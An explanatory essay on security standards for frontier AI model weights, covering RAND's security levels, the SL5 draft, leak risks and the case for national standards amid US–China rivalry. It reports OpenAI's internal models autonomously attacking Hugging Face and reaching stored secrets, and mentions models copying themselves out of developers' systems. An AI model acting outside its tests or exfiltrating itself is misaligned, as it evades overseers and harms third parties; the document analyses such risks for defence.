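# National and International Security Standards for Advanced AI, and the US–China Race Framing

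## What has to be secured, against whom, and what a security standard is

Security standards for advanced AI specify the protections a developer must have against theft, leaks and tampering, and a way to judge whether it has them. They mainly cover frontier models, which are the most capable models at the time or close to it. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard such models. Governments care because a capable enough model could help its holder break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and because a copy works as well as the original anywhere.

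Most of the companies that build frontier models are in the United States or China. The two governments spy on each other, and many people, especially in Washington, describe AI development as a race between them that one side will win. Each state could set its own security standard, a group of allies could set one together, or all states could agree on one. Which of these is best depends partly on whether the race description is right and how it affects either country's willingness to secure its models.

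### Model weights, and what else is worth stealing

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. The weights are then stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND and the starting point for most later work on the subject, gives two reasons for guarding the weights before anything else. One is that the weights contain the result of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Those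 figures are old, but a gap that large between the cost of making a model and the cost of using it makes theft attractive. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

The other reason is that weights are comparatively easy to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can remember an architecture, and training data often comes from public web pages that the developer does not control.

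METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives another reason to secure the weights in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of developers' written safety policies. Refusal training and user monitoring protect the public only while no one outside the developer has the weights. A company can cut off a customer who asks its online service for help with a pathogen, but it can't stop someone who is running their own copy of the model.

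Training methods are valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held, a rival who acquired two years' worth of someone else's methods would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same result.

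Unreleased models and research may come to matter more than anything a company sells. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect this once AI systems do most of a developer's research, because a model's value will then lie increasingly in what it can discover inside the company. They would therefore protect research code as well as weights. They would also protect what goes into a model, where an attacker could plant a hidden flaw, and what comes out of it, which a rival could learn from. Their list of threats includes models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at this.

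### Four ways capability leaves a developer

A thief who copies a model's weights may keep the copy secret, and the developer may never find out. The theft adds one holder, and if that holder is a state, it has its own reasons not to share the copy.

A leak makes the weights available to many people against the developer's wishes, whether through a thief, an insider or a mistake. RAND found that by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A theft can later become a leak if the thief guards the copy badly or publishes it.

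Distillation lets a rival copy part of a model's ability without breaking in or obtaining its weights. The rival asks a stronger model many questions, often as an ordinary paying customer, and trains its own model on the answers. RAND lists distillation among the attacks a developer should prepare for, and xAI says in its safety policy that it guards against large-scale extraction of its models' written-out reasoning. But a developer cannot lock up the answers as it can the weights, because the answers are what it sells.

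Finally, a developer may publish the weights on purpose, which makes the model open-weight. RAND excludes open-weight models from its analysis because there is no benefit in guarding one copy of something anyone can download. The important decision for these models comes earlier, when the developer considers whether they are safe to publish.

A security standard protects best against theft and leaks, less well against distillation, and not at all against open release unless it also restricts what a developer may publish.

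### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national-security officials and fourteen staff of frontier AI companies, and collected 38 routes by which an attacker could get at a model's weights. Many are familiar from other industries, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and phishing emails. Few companies plan for others, such as bribing an engineer, placing a spy among the job applicants, reading the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, or staging an armed break-in. RAND found real cases of the great majority of the 38 routes. Some of the equipment is cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

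The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each class against an ordinary technology company. Those scores strongly influenced the security levels, SL1 to SL5. A protection belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks. Each level is a claim about which attacker a system would probably stop, and its list of measures is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

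| Level | Attacker it should stop | A typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never on anyone's laptop |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
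| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading state hacking groups | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the world |

The SL4 protection relies on the files being large. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave the building, which gives guards and alarms a chance to detect the theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it would cripple legitimate work and fail anyway.

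That disagreement is typical of the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, and for the most capable attackers that opinion rests on operations that mostly stay secret. An SL4 rating therefore deserves less confidence than a fire rating. RAND called its lists neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

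Two further points from RAND's analysis matter for any standard meant to cover more than one developer or country. First, the routes of attack are largely independent, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Excellent software security does not help if a second, forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server. Second, RAND mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret. A company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government regularly uses state power against domestic targets.

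Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They found 44 attack routes and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which supplement the levels for weights. Insights live in code, chat messages and people's memories, and a careless remark at a conference can give one away. The main defence is therefore to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of anything important. At the top two levels, this could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company may reasonably secure its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

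### The SL5 draft standard

RAND described SL5 but left the engineering to others. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. The draft is by Thiergart and colleagues, and its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed does not signal endorsement.

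The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls kept by NIST, the US government's standards institute. An overlay picks controls from the catalogue, adjusts them to a particular risk and adds guidance. The web edition of the draft has 43 controls in 10 families. They cover only what a developer must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The developer would also have to add most of the controls that high-security organisations already use. The standard is meant to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a developer to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

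To defend against an operation with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years of time and up to a billion dollars, Thiergart and colleagues would put all development on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the machines that handle weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves". Each enclave would be inside one building and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth would stop the weights from flowing out even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks.

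This would place a heavy burden on developers. They increasingly want to train one model across several sites, and the disk rule might make that impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest daily exchanges on physical media as a workaround. Current chips also lack some of the features the draft requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, the protection of the chip's memory depends on the host computer's processor, which an attacker might control. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. If companies can meet a standard only with help from a state's security services, it is hard to hand that standard to an international body.

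### What developers say they meet

METR found that twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025. Eleven of these policies covered the security of model weights, but they are hard to compare.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace whole research teams. It adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Microsoft promises to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which matches RAND's definition of SL3 without using the label. xAI says it can stop motivated non-state attackers. Meta's strongest protections go as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". OpenAI lists practices such as access management and auditing,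 but doesn't tie them to a specific class of attacker. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has its own four levels, and its level 2 should already make theft by state-sponsored groups highly unlikely, which is far more protection than RAND's SL2 provides. The same label can therefore mean quite different protections, and a common standard would at least remove that confusion.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put its "ASL-3" protections in place, including a limit on outbound traffic meant to stop anyone from stealing a model's full weights, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company meant the protections to defeat most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that target many organisations. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and some insiders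 with privileged access.

Anthropic has more recently been franker about the limits of its security. In the October edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) set July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its internal systems, but said it could not guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also said its AI systems could plausibly automate all the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing will exist before the hardening is complete, and a year or more before anyone could switch to SL5. In a May 2026 entry in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, the core of the SL5 draft, were feasible within one to two years. That doubt may have eased, since by October the company had built prototypes of such an environment and planned to run some models in isolation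 soon. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its page on the group behind the draft, the Institute for Security and Technology also thought automated AI research would probably arrive before SL5.

An outside estimate is consistent with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of companies' internal models, places frontier developers at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. The estimate is based on public documents and a series of lapses at Anthropic, not on an audit. In the most serious lapse, in April 2026, access given to a contractor let an unauthorised group use Mythos Preview, a model that the company had released only to selected partners. As far as the essay reports, the group did not obtain the model's weights. The incident is therefore some evidence of weak everyday security, but it reveals little about how well the weights are protected.

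Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company. It blacks out parts of the public version to avoid informing attackers, a sensible precaution that also leaves the public unable to check. Under its ASL-3 standard, independent testers may examine the defences, but the findings go to management. In April 2026 Anthropic took the modest step of giving the trust the power to request external review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also points out that the roadmap's targets are public goals and not commitments.

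There is no settled method for outside inspections either. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders in industry, government and research what the field most needs, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells such assessments. But the gap is real, and it weakens every proposal for a standard, because if nobody can check compliance, the standard has to rely largely on companies' word.

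### Who writes it, who enforces it, whom it binds

Deciding whether AI security standards should be national or international involves at least three choices: who writes the standard, who enforces it, and whom it binds.

RAND's security levels were written privately, bind nobody, and are not enforced by anyone. The same is true of the SL5 draft for now, although its authors have told applicants to MATS, a research training programme, that they are working with NIST and the labs towards voluntary industry standards. NIST, a government body, is also writing its own overlays for securing AI systems, which it now calls "super intelligence" systems. An overlay binds a private company only once a law or contract requires it.

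Existing law splits the roles in other ways. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The state enforces this duty, but each company decides what its framework contains. The clause on weights refers only to "internal or external parties" and does not specify how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for their models. The code covers many countries, but its promises bind only the companies that sign it.

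A national standard is one that a single state sets and enforces for developers within its reach. That reach can extend abroad, for example when a government buys only from companies that comply. An international standard is one that several states or an international body agree on. It may be voluntary or binding, and open to all or limited to allies. Mixed forms are fairly common in other fields. For example, states can agree on one text and leave each government to enforce it at home.

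Four positions on whom a security standard should cover have serious defenders. Some want each state to write and enforce its own standard, because a company attacked by another state needs intelligence services and courts, which only a state has. Others want the United States and its allies to share a standard, so that models are equally safe in every allied data centre. A more ambitious proposal would bind every state, including China, because a leaked model reaches everyone wherever the leak began. Others want the United States and China to secure their own models without a common standard, but to keep talking about the dangers they both face.

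## Why a leaked model has consequences everywhere, wherever the theft began

A leaked model can do harm in any country, for mostly mechanical reasons. How far the harm can spread partly determines how many governments should have a say in a company's security. If a break-in at a company in California could hurt only Californians, California could reasonably set the rules alone.

### How one copy becomes many

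The file that holds a model's weights can be copied exactly, any number of times. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the developer won't notice anything missing.

A leaked model is a large file, but modern networks can handle it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy, it transfers in about 2.2 hours, or twice that if each weight takes two bytes. A developer's cap on outgoing data slows only the first copy, because nobody can impose it on later ones. On file-sharing networks, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so the person who first posted it can soon go offline without stopping the spread.

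Once a model's weights have leaked, nobody can get them back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain why in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence whose advisory panel has members nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, including China. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, which puts off casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that someone has stored at home or posted elsewhere. A company can change a stolen password or patch a known software flaw, but it has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. It also can't fix faults in leaked copies, whereas it can fix a model that it runs as an online service for every customer at once.

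The holder of a copy can also remove its safeguards. The developer's monitoring and limits on users don't apply to a stolen copy, and further training can undo the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but retraining a stolen copy to comply would erase most of that improvement.

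Developers can make such retraining harder. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. This works best for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. It is harder to apply to hacking, because much of that ability comes from the programming skill that customers pay for. Removing the material may also weaken some of the model's useful abilities.

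The state where the theft took place can arrest a thief it catches, order local websites to delete the files, and fine the developer for carelessness. But it can do little about a copy of the model on a server in a country whose government refuses to help or doesn't know the server exists.

### What it takes to run a copy

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make frontier developers seek government approval, slightly overstates the value of the weights when it calls having them "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". Whoever trained the model also has the methods, staff and chips to make the next one. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle an AI crisis, quotes RAND's more careful view that having the weights allows cheap use of the full model in some but not all cases.

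Much depends on hardware, because a model has to fit into the fast memory of specialised chips to answer at a reasonable speed. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory, barely enough for our trillion-weight model and the working space it needs. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but much less to rent for a short job. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory required but reduce quality somewhat.

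Almost any government or well-funded criminal group could therefore run a leaked frontier model. But a state that wanted thousands of copies working as researchers day and night would need a large data centre full of advanced chips, which few countries have. A thief would also probably pay more for each answer than the original developer, which spreads the cost of its hardware over millions of customers. A lack of computing power therefore limits how much most holders can do with a leaked model, but doesn't stop them from using it. How much protection that offers depends on how much harm a small amount of use can do.

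### The weakest link

If a leak anywhere has effects everywhere, the risk to the rest of the world depends on the chance that at least one developer has a leak. Suppose six developers have equally dangerous models. Five each have a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the sixth, which is less careful, has a 20% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

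To find the chance that none of the six leaks, multiply their individual chances of getting through the year safely. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

1 − 0.98^5 × 0.80 ≈ 28%

| Change | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| The five careful developers halve their risk to 1% each | 24% |
| The five careful developers remove their risk entirely | 20% |
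| The sixth developer halves its risk to 10% | 19% |
| The sixth developer matches the others at 2% | 11% |

Most of the total risk here comes from the sixth developer, and work at the other five can't reduce that share. Halving the sixth developer's risk therefore lowers the total more than eliminating the risk at the other five.

The risk also accumulates over time. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 80%. Bringing the sixth developer up to the others' level would cut that to about 45%, a large improvement but still a high risk. Adding developers also raises the risk, even if they are careful. Twenty developers, each with a 2% annual risk, would together have a 33% chance of at least one leak each year, which is higher than the chance for the original six.

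The sum assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a leak at one developer makes a leak at another no more or less likely. That is probably false, partly because developers share suppliers and software, so a single flaw may expose several of them at once. In an extreme case, the five careful developers would leak only in years when the sixth did too. The yearly chance of at least one leak would then be 20%, and nothing the five did could reduce it, but halving the sixth's risk would halve it. Shared flaws therefore strengthen the case for starting with the weakest developer, although they also mean that several models could leak together.

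Attackers also choose their targets. A thief who would accept any frontier model will go where the defences are poor. Suppose the five careful developers halve their risk, and the attackers they turn away raise the sixth's risk from 20% to 25%. The total risk rises to about 29%, so the spending on security has left the world slightly worse off. If the weakest developer improves instead, attackers may move to the other five, but those are harder targets.

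The assumption that all the models are equally dangerous matters more. Developers behind the frontier often have less to spend on security, but their models can also do less. On average, the five careful developers produce 0.1 leaks a year between them and the sixth produces 0.2. If the harm from separate leaks simply adds up, halving the sixth's risk prevents more harm than halving the risk at the other five only if its model would do more than half as much damage as one of theirs. A regulator should therefore prioritize the developer with the worst combination of weak security and dangerous capabilities, which won't always be the one with the weakest security.

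However, a model half a year behind the leading ones may still be dangerous. Frontier models are improving so quickly that it may have capabilities that worried governments when leading models first had them.

The sum also leaves out who has the power to act. A government can make companies in its territory improve their security, but if the weakest developer is abroad, it may only be able to bargain or offer help.

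### Secret theft by a state

A spy agency that steals a model's weights will usually want to keep them to itself. Publishing them would give up the advantage and might reveal how the agency got in. At first, the harm falls mainly on the agency's rivals and on others it wants to spy on, such as dissidents living abroad. People in countries outside the rivalry may notice nothing.

The loss could be severe for the rivals. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the most valuable targets are the models that companies use internally for months before release. A state that steals only released models stays behind, but it can catch up by stealing models as soon as they are trained. They write that if China stole a system able to automate AI research, its plentiful energy and willingness to build at scale could shift the global balance of technological power in its favour.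 They write as Americans worried about losing a lead, and their argument depends on China having enough advanced chips as well as electricity, because a stolen research system is more useful the more copies the thief can run.

A secret theft may not remain secret, however, because the model can leak from every new holder. If a state steals a copy from one of the six developers in the earlier example, and that copy has a 10% yearly chance of leaking, the overall chance of a leak rises from 28% to about 35%. The developer can do nothing about this added risk. If the state then shares the model with its army, its contractors and a few favoured companies, there are still more places from which it can leak.

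Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous files before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had reportedly come from the US National Security Agency, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later an attack known as WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many computers in English hospitals. Microsoft had already issued a patch, which protected organisations that installed it in time. A patch could not disable a leaked model, though defenders could still fix the flaws it is used to find.

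Even states with no interest in the rivalry between the United States and China have reason to care if one steals a model from the other, because they may eventually suffer if the thief is careless with it.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known leak, and one of the earliest, involved Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta announced them in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest model on ordinary laptops. As far as is publicly known, the weights were passed on by someone with permission to hold them, or someone close to such a person, and nobody broke into Meta. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

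In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model named "Miqu" on Hugging Face, and people soon suspected from its answers that it came from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mistral had put a watermark in the model, which helped establish its origin but couldn't be used to recover it. Instead of demanding that the user take the files down, Mensch suggested adding a credit to Mistral.

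Neither leak seems to have caused serious harm, mainly because the models were weak by today's standards. The leaks are better evidence of how weights escape than of the damage that follows. In both cases, the weak point was among the people to whom the developer had given copies. The six-company calculation should therefore count every customer, partner and cloud host that holds the weights, as well as the developers themselves.

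Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's finding that at least one frontier model had leaked irreversibly by 2024 if "theft" means that an attacker broke in and took the weights, since the known leaks began with people who already had access. Thefts may also go unreported, because a good spy leaves no public trace and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet by choice or at its government's request. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that criminals and activists haven't succeeded, since they would probably sell or publish what they took, but it is much weaker evidence that states haven't.

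AI companies in both the US and China have had security failures, some from deliberate attacks and others from small mistakes. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2023 break-in at OpenAI in which a hacker read internal messages and learned how the company's researchers design models. In January 2025, security researchers found a way into the databases of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That July, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such access lets someone use a model without holding its weights, and xAI could in principle cut it off once it knew.

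No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public between then and early December 2026, but a new kind of intruder did appear that year. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to *AISN #78*, an edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys.

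The newsletter's headline describes internal models as "escaping", meaning that they acted outside the tests they were supposed to stay in, not that their weights ended up on somebody else's computers. OpenAI could still turn the models off, which a developer can't do after a leak. But the incident does bear on weight security, because an AI agent that can collect passwords inside a company's network threatens everything those passwords protect.

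### What a copy without safeguards could do

The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did against Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so it cautioned that the results don't describe the versions the public uses. Testing without those safeguards makes the results especially useful for understanding leaks, because a stolen copy whose new owner had trained away its refusals would be in much the same condition.

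Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it has no deliberate weakness for models to find. Each model began on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. Its only instruction was to obtain a stored form of the research section's administrator password, which would give it control of that section.

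*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models did original security research during the test, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a smaller and much weaker AISI network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

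A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but such a run probably needs a handful of servers at most. The need for computing power would therefore do little to stop someone with a leaked copy from attacking a few chosen targets, though it would be a bigger obstacle to attacking thousands at once.

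Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, so the models didn't have to hide. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A router set up by mistake also let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they effectively started with a foothold that a real attacker would have had to gain. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

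Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks better supporting software or larger budgets could have improved their results. In Thesis9's summary of the test, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' general ability, but the test doesn't show whether they could get past an alert security team, because it didn't include one.

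*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, provides a check on the British result. Irregular set the model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top "Elite" class. The best-defended systems may therefore still withstand attacks using a leaked copy of GPT-6 Astra, but most hospitals, town councils and small firms are far less well defended.

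In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. This may be because the strongest models were still behind their developers' safeguards. If so, that is a reason to protect the weights, since a leak would remove those safeguards. Other possible explanations are that criminals are slow to change their methods or that many attacks haven't come to light yet.

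Hacking is the best-measured danger, but it may not be the worst. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A leak would remove much of that protection. No test like AISI's measures how much such a model could help a novice in a real laboratory, so the size of this risk is much less certain.

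### Who bears the harm

A developer whose weights are stolen loses its lead, some customers and perhaps its reputation. But it doesn't bear the harm when a hospital on another continent has to turn patients away after an attack. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, and in the case of a leak much of the rest may fall on people who never used the product. A company left to itself will therefore tend to spend less on security than the world as a whole would want.

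A government can correct this for harm to its own citizens by ordering the company to spend more, but it has a weaker reason to count harm to foreigners. A leak from a laboratory in Hangzhou would give American criminals a new tool, and a leak from one in San Francisco would do the same for criminals in China. The American and Chinese governments each at least have authority over some of the developers whose failures could hurt their people.

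Most states have no frontier developer, so they can't inspect one or order it to improve its security, and they rarely know how well any developer protects its weights. A developer or its government could raise the risk to these states by cutting a security budget, and the states might never hear about it. After a leak, they would have to defend themselves against the model as best they could.

Countries' defences against cyberattacks vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, which found large regional differences in how prepared respondents thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measured opinion, not readiness, but poorer states would plausibly suffer more from the same leaked model because they have fewer security specialists and more outdated software. After the Zero Energy results,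 the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. This applies outside Britain too, but few countries have an agency like the NCSC to help them act on the warning.

A leak of the newest model would make this worse by immediately ending defenders' head start. When a new ability appears first in a closed model, trusted defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, which for hacking now takes roughly four months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the leaked model was still unreleased, most defenders would never have used it. Access during the head start is also uneven. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking only to a small group of approved security users. A water company in a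 country with no ties to OpenAI may not be among them, yet it would face the same leaked model as everyone else.

Publicly available weights also help people who could never afford to train a model, for instance by letting them adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers made good use of LLaMA after it leaked. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, a leak may even leave poorer countries better off. That becomes less likely as models become able to break into hardened networks by themselves, because a country needs chips and engineers to benefit from a leaked model but can be attacked with one even if it has neither.

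## The case for national standards

People who want each state to write and enforce its own security standard argue that a leak can do harm in any country but begins at a company that some government can inspect, fine and protect. American supporters add that a handful of US companies hold the most capable models, and that other states want to steal them. They argue that only a government can stop another government's spies, and that Washington can act years before diplomats could finish a treaty. If it doesn't, they warn, theft will wipe out whatever lead the United States has over China.

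### What only a state can do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, by about 2027, and that they guarded their secrets little better than an ordinary start-up. His evidence was mostly that intelligence agencies had already broken into iPhones with nothing but a phone number, altered Google's source code, and infiltrated a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He also cited a security expert's estimate that even if companies made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably steal them if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something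 close to a government project.

Legal power matters here as much as skill. A company can check a job applicant's references and hire guards, but it can't search intelligence files, threaten a leaker with prison, or deploy soldiers. The US government can do all of these things. Its National Security Agency (NSA) also breaks into foreign networks, so it knows how a foreign agency would break into an American one. The NSA might also learn of a planned theft by spying on the thieves, which no company can lawfully do.

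*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes three tiers of regulation. Developers of low-risk models would disclose a little information and otherwise go unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to evaluate them for safety and keep the weights and newest methods secret. The most dangerous models would get near-military security, with government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a system for classifying the models and their methods as state secrets. A task force of company heads, independent scientists and security officials would assign models to tiers, partly based on how well each model plans and acts on its own.

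Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed that federal law require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold valued disclosure but pointed out that it doesn't keep spies out. He also thought prosecution came too late, because it catches spies who have already got in. His example, which Aschenbrenner also mentions, is a Chinese national whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI technology from Google.

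This is the most convincing part of the national case, and it fits the doubts in the SL5 draft about whether a private company can vet its own staff. But governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and the NSA lost the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published. If a government takes copies of frontier models to test them, the models could leak from the government as well.

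### What a theft would cost

Like Delaney and Acharya, Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model able to automate AI research. He thought such a theft would also make the technology more dangerous by shortening the American lead. With a lead of one or two years, American developers would have time to slow down and check that their systems were safe, but if the lead were only one or two months, he expected both sides to skip precautions.

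He also explained why companies wouldn't solve the problem on their own. Suppose strict security slows research by 10%. A company that adopts it alone falls behind the others, so they all put it off. One government can impose a rule that slows them all equally, so that none loses ground to another. The country then keeps 90% of its research speed, and nobody else has the results. Without the rule, American companies move at full speed, but their rivals get everything they produce.

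The obvious difficulty is that Chinese companies wouldn't face the 10% delay. Aschenbrenner argued that secrecy more than makes up for the delay, because rivals who can't steal the results have to produce them themselves. The size of that benefit depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from theft. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but warned that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. By June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He had predicted that poor security would lead to a narrow gap, but good Chinese research, published methods and distillation would produce the same result, so the gap doesn't show how much theft contributed.

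People disagree about whether the US and China are in a race. The case for a national standard doesn't depend entirely on there being one, since Aschenbrenner also wanted to keep model weights from terrorists and from states such as North Korea.

Its defenders add that time is short. Arnold observed that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months. Treaties are slow by comparison. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect four years later.

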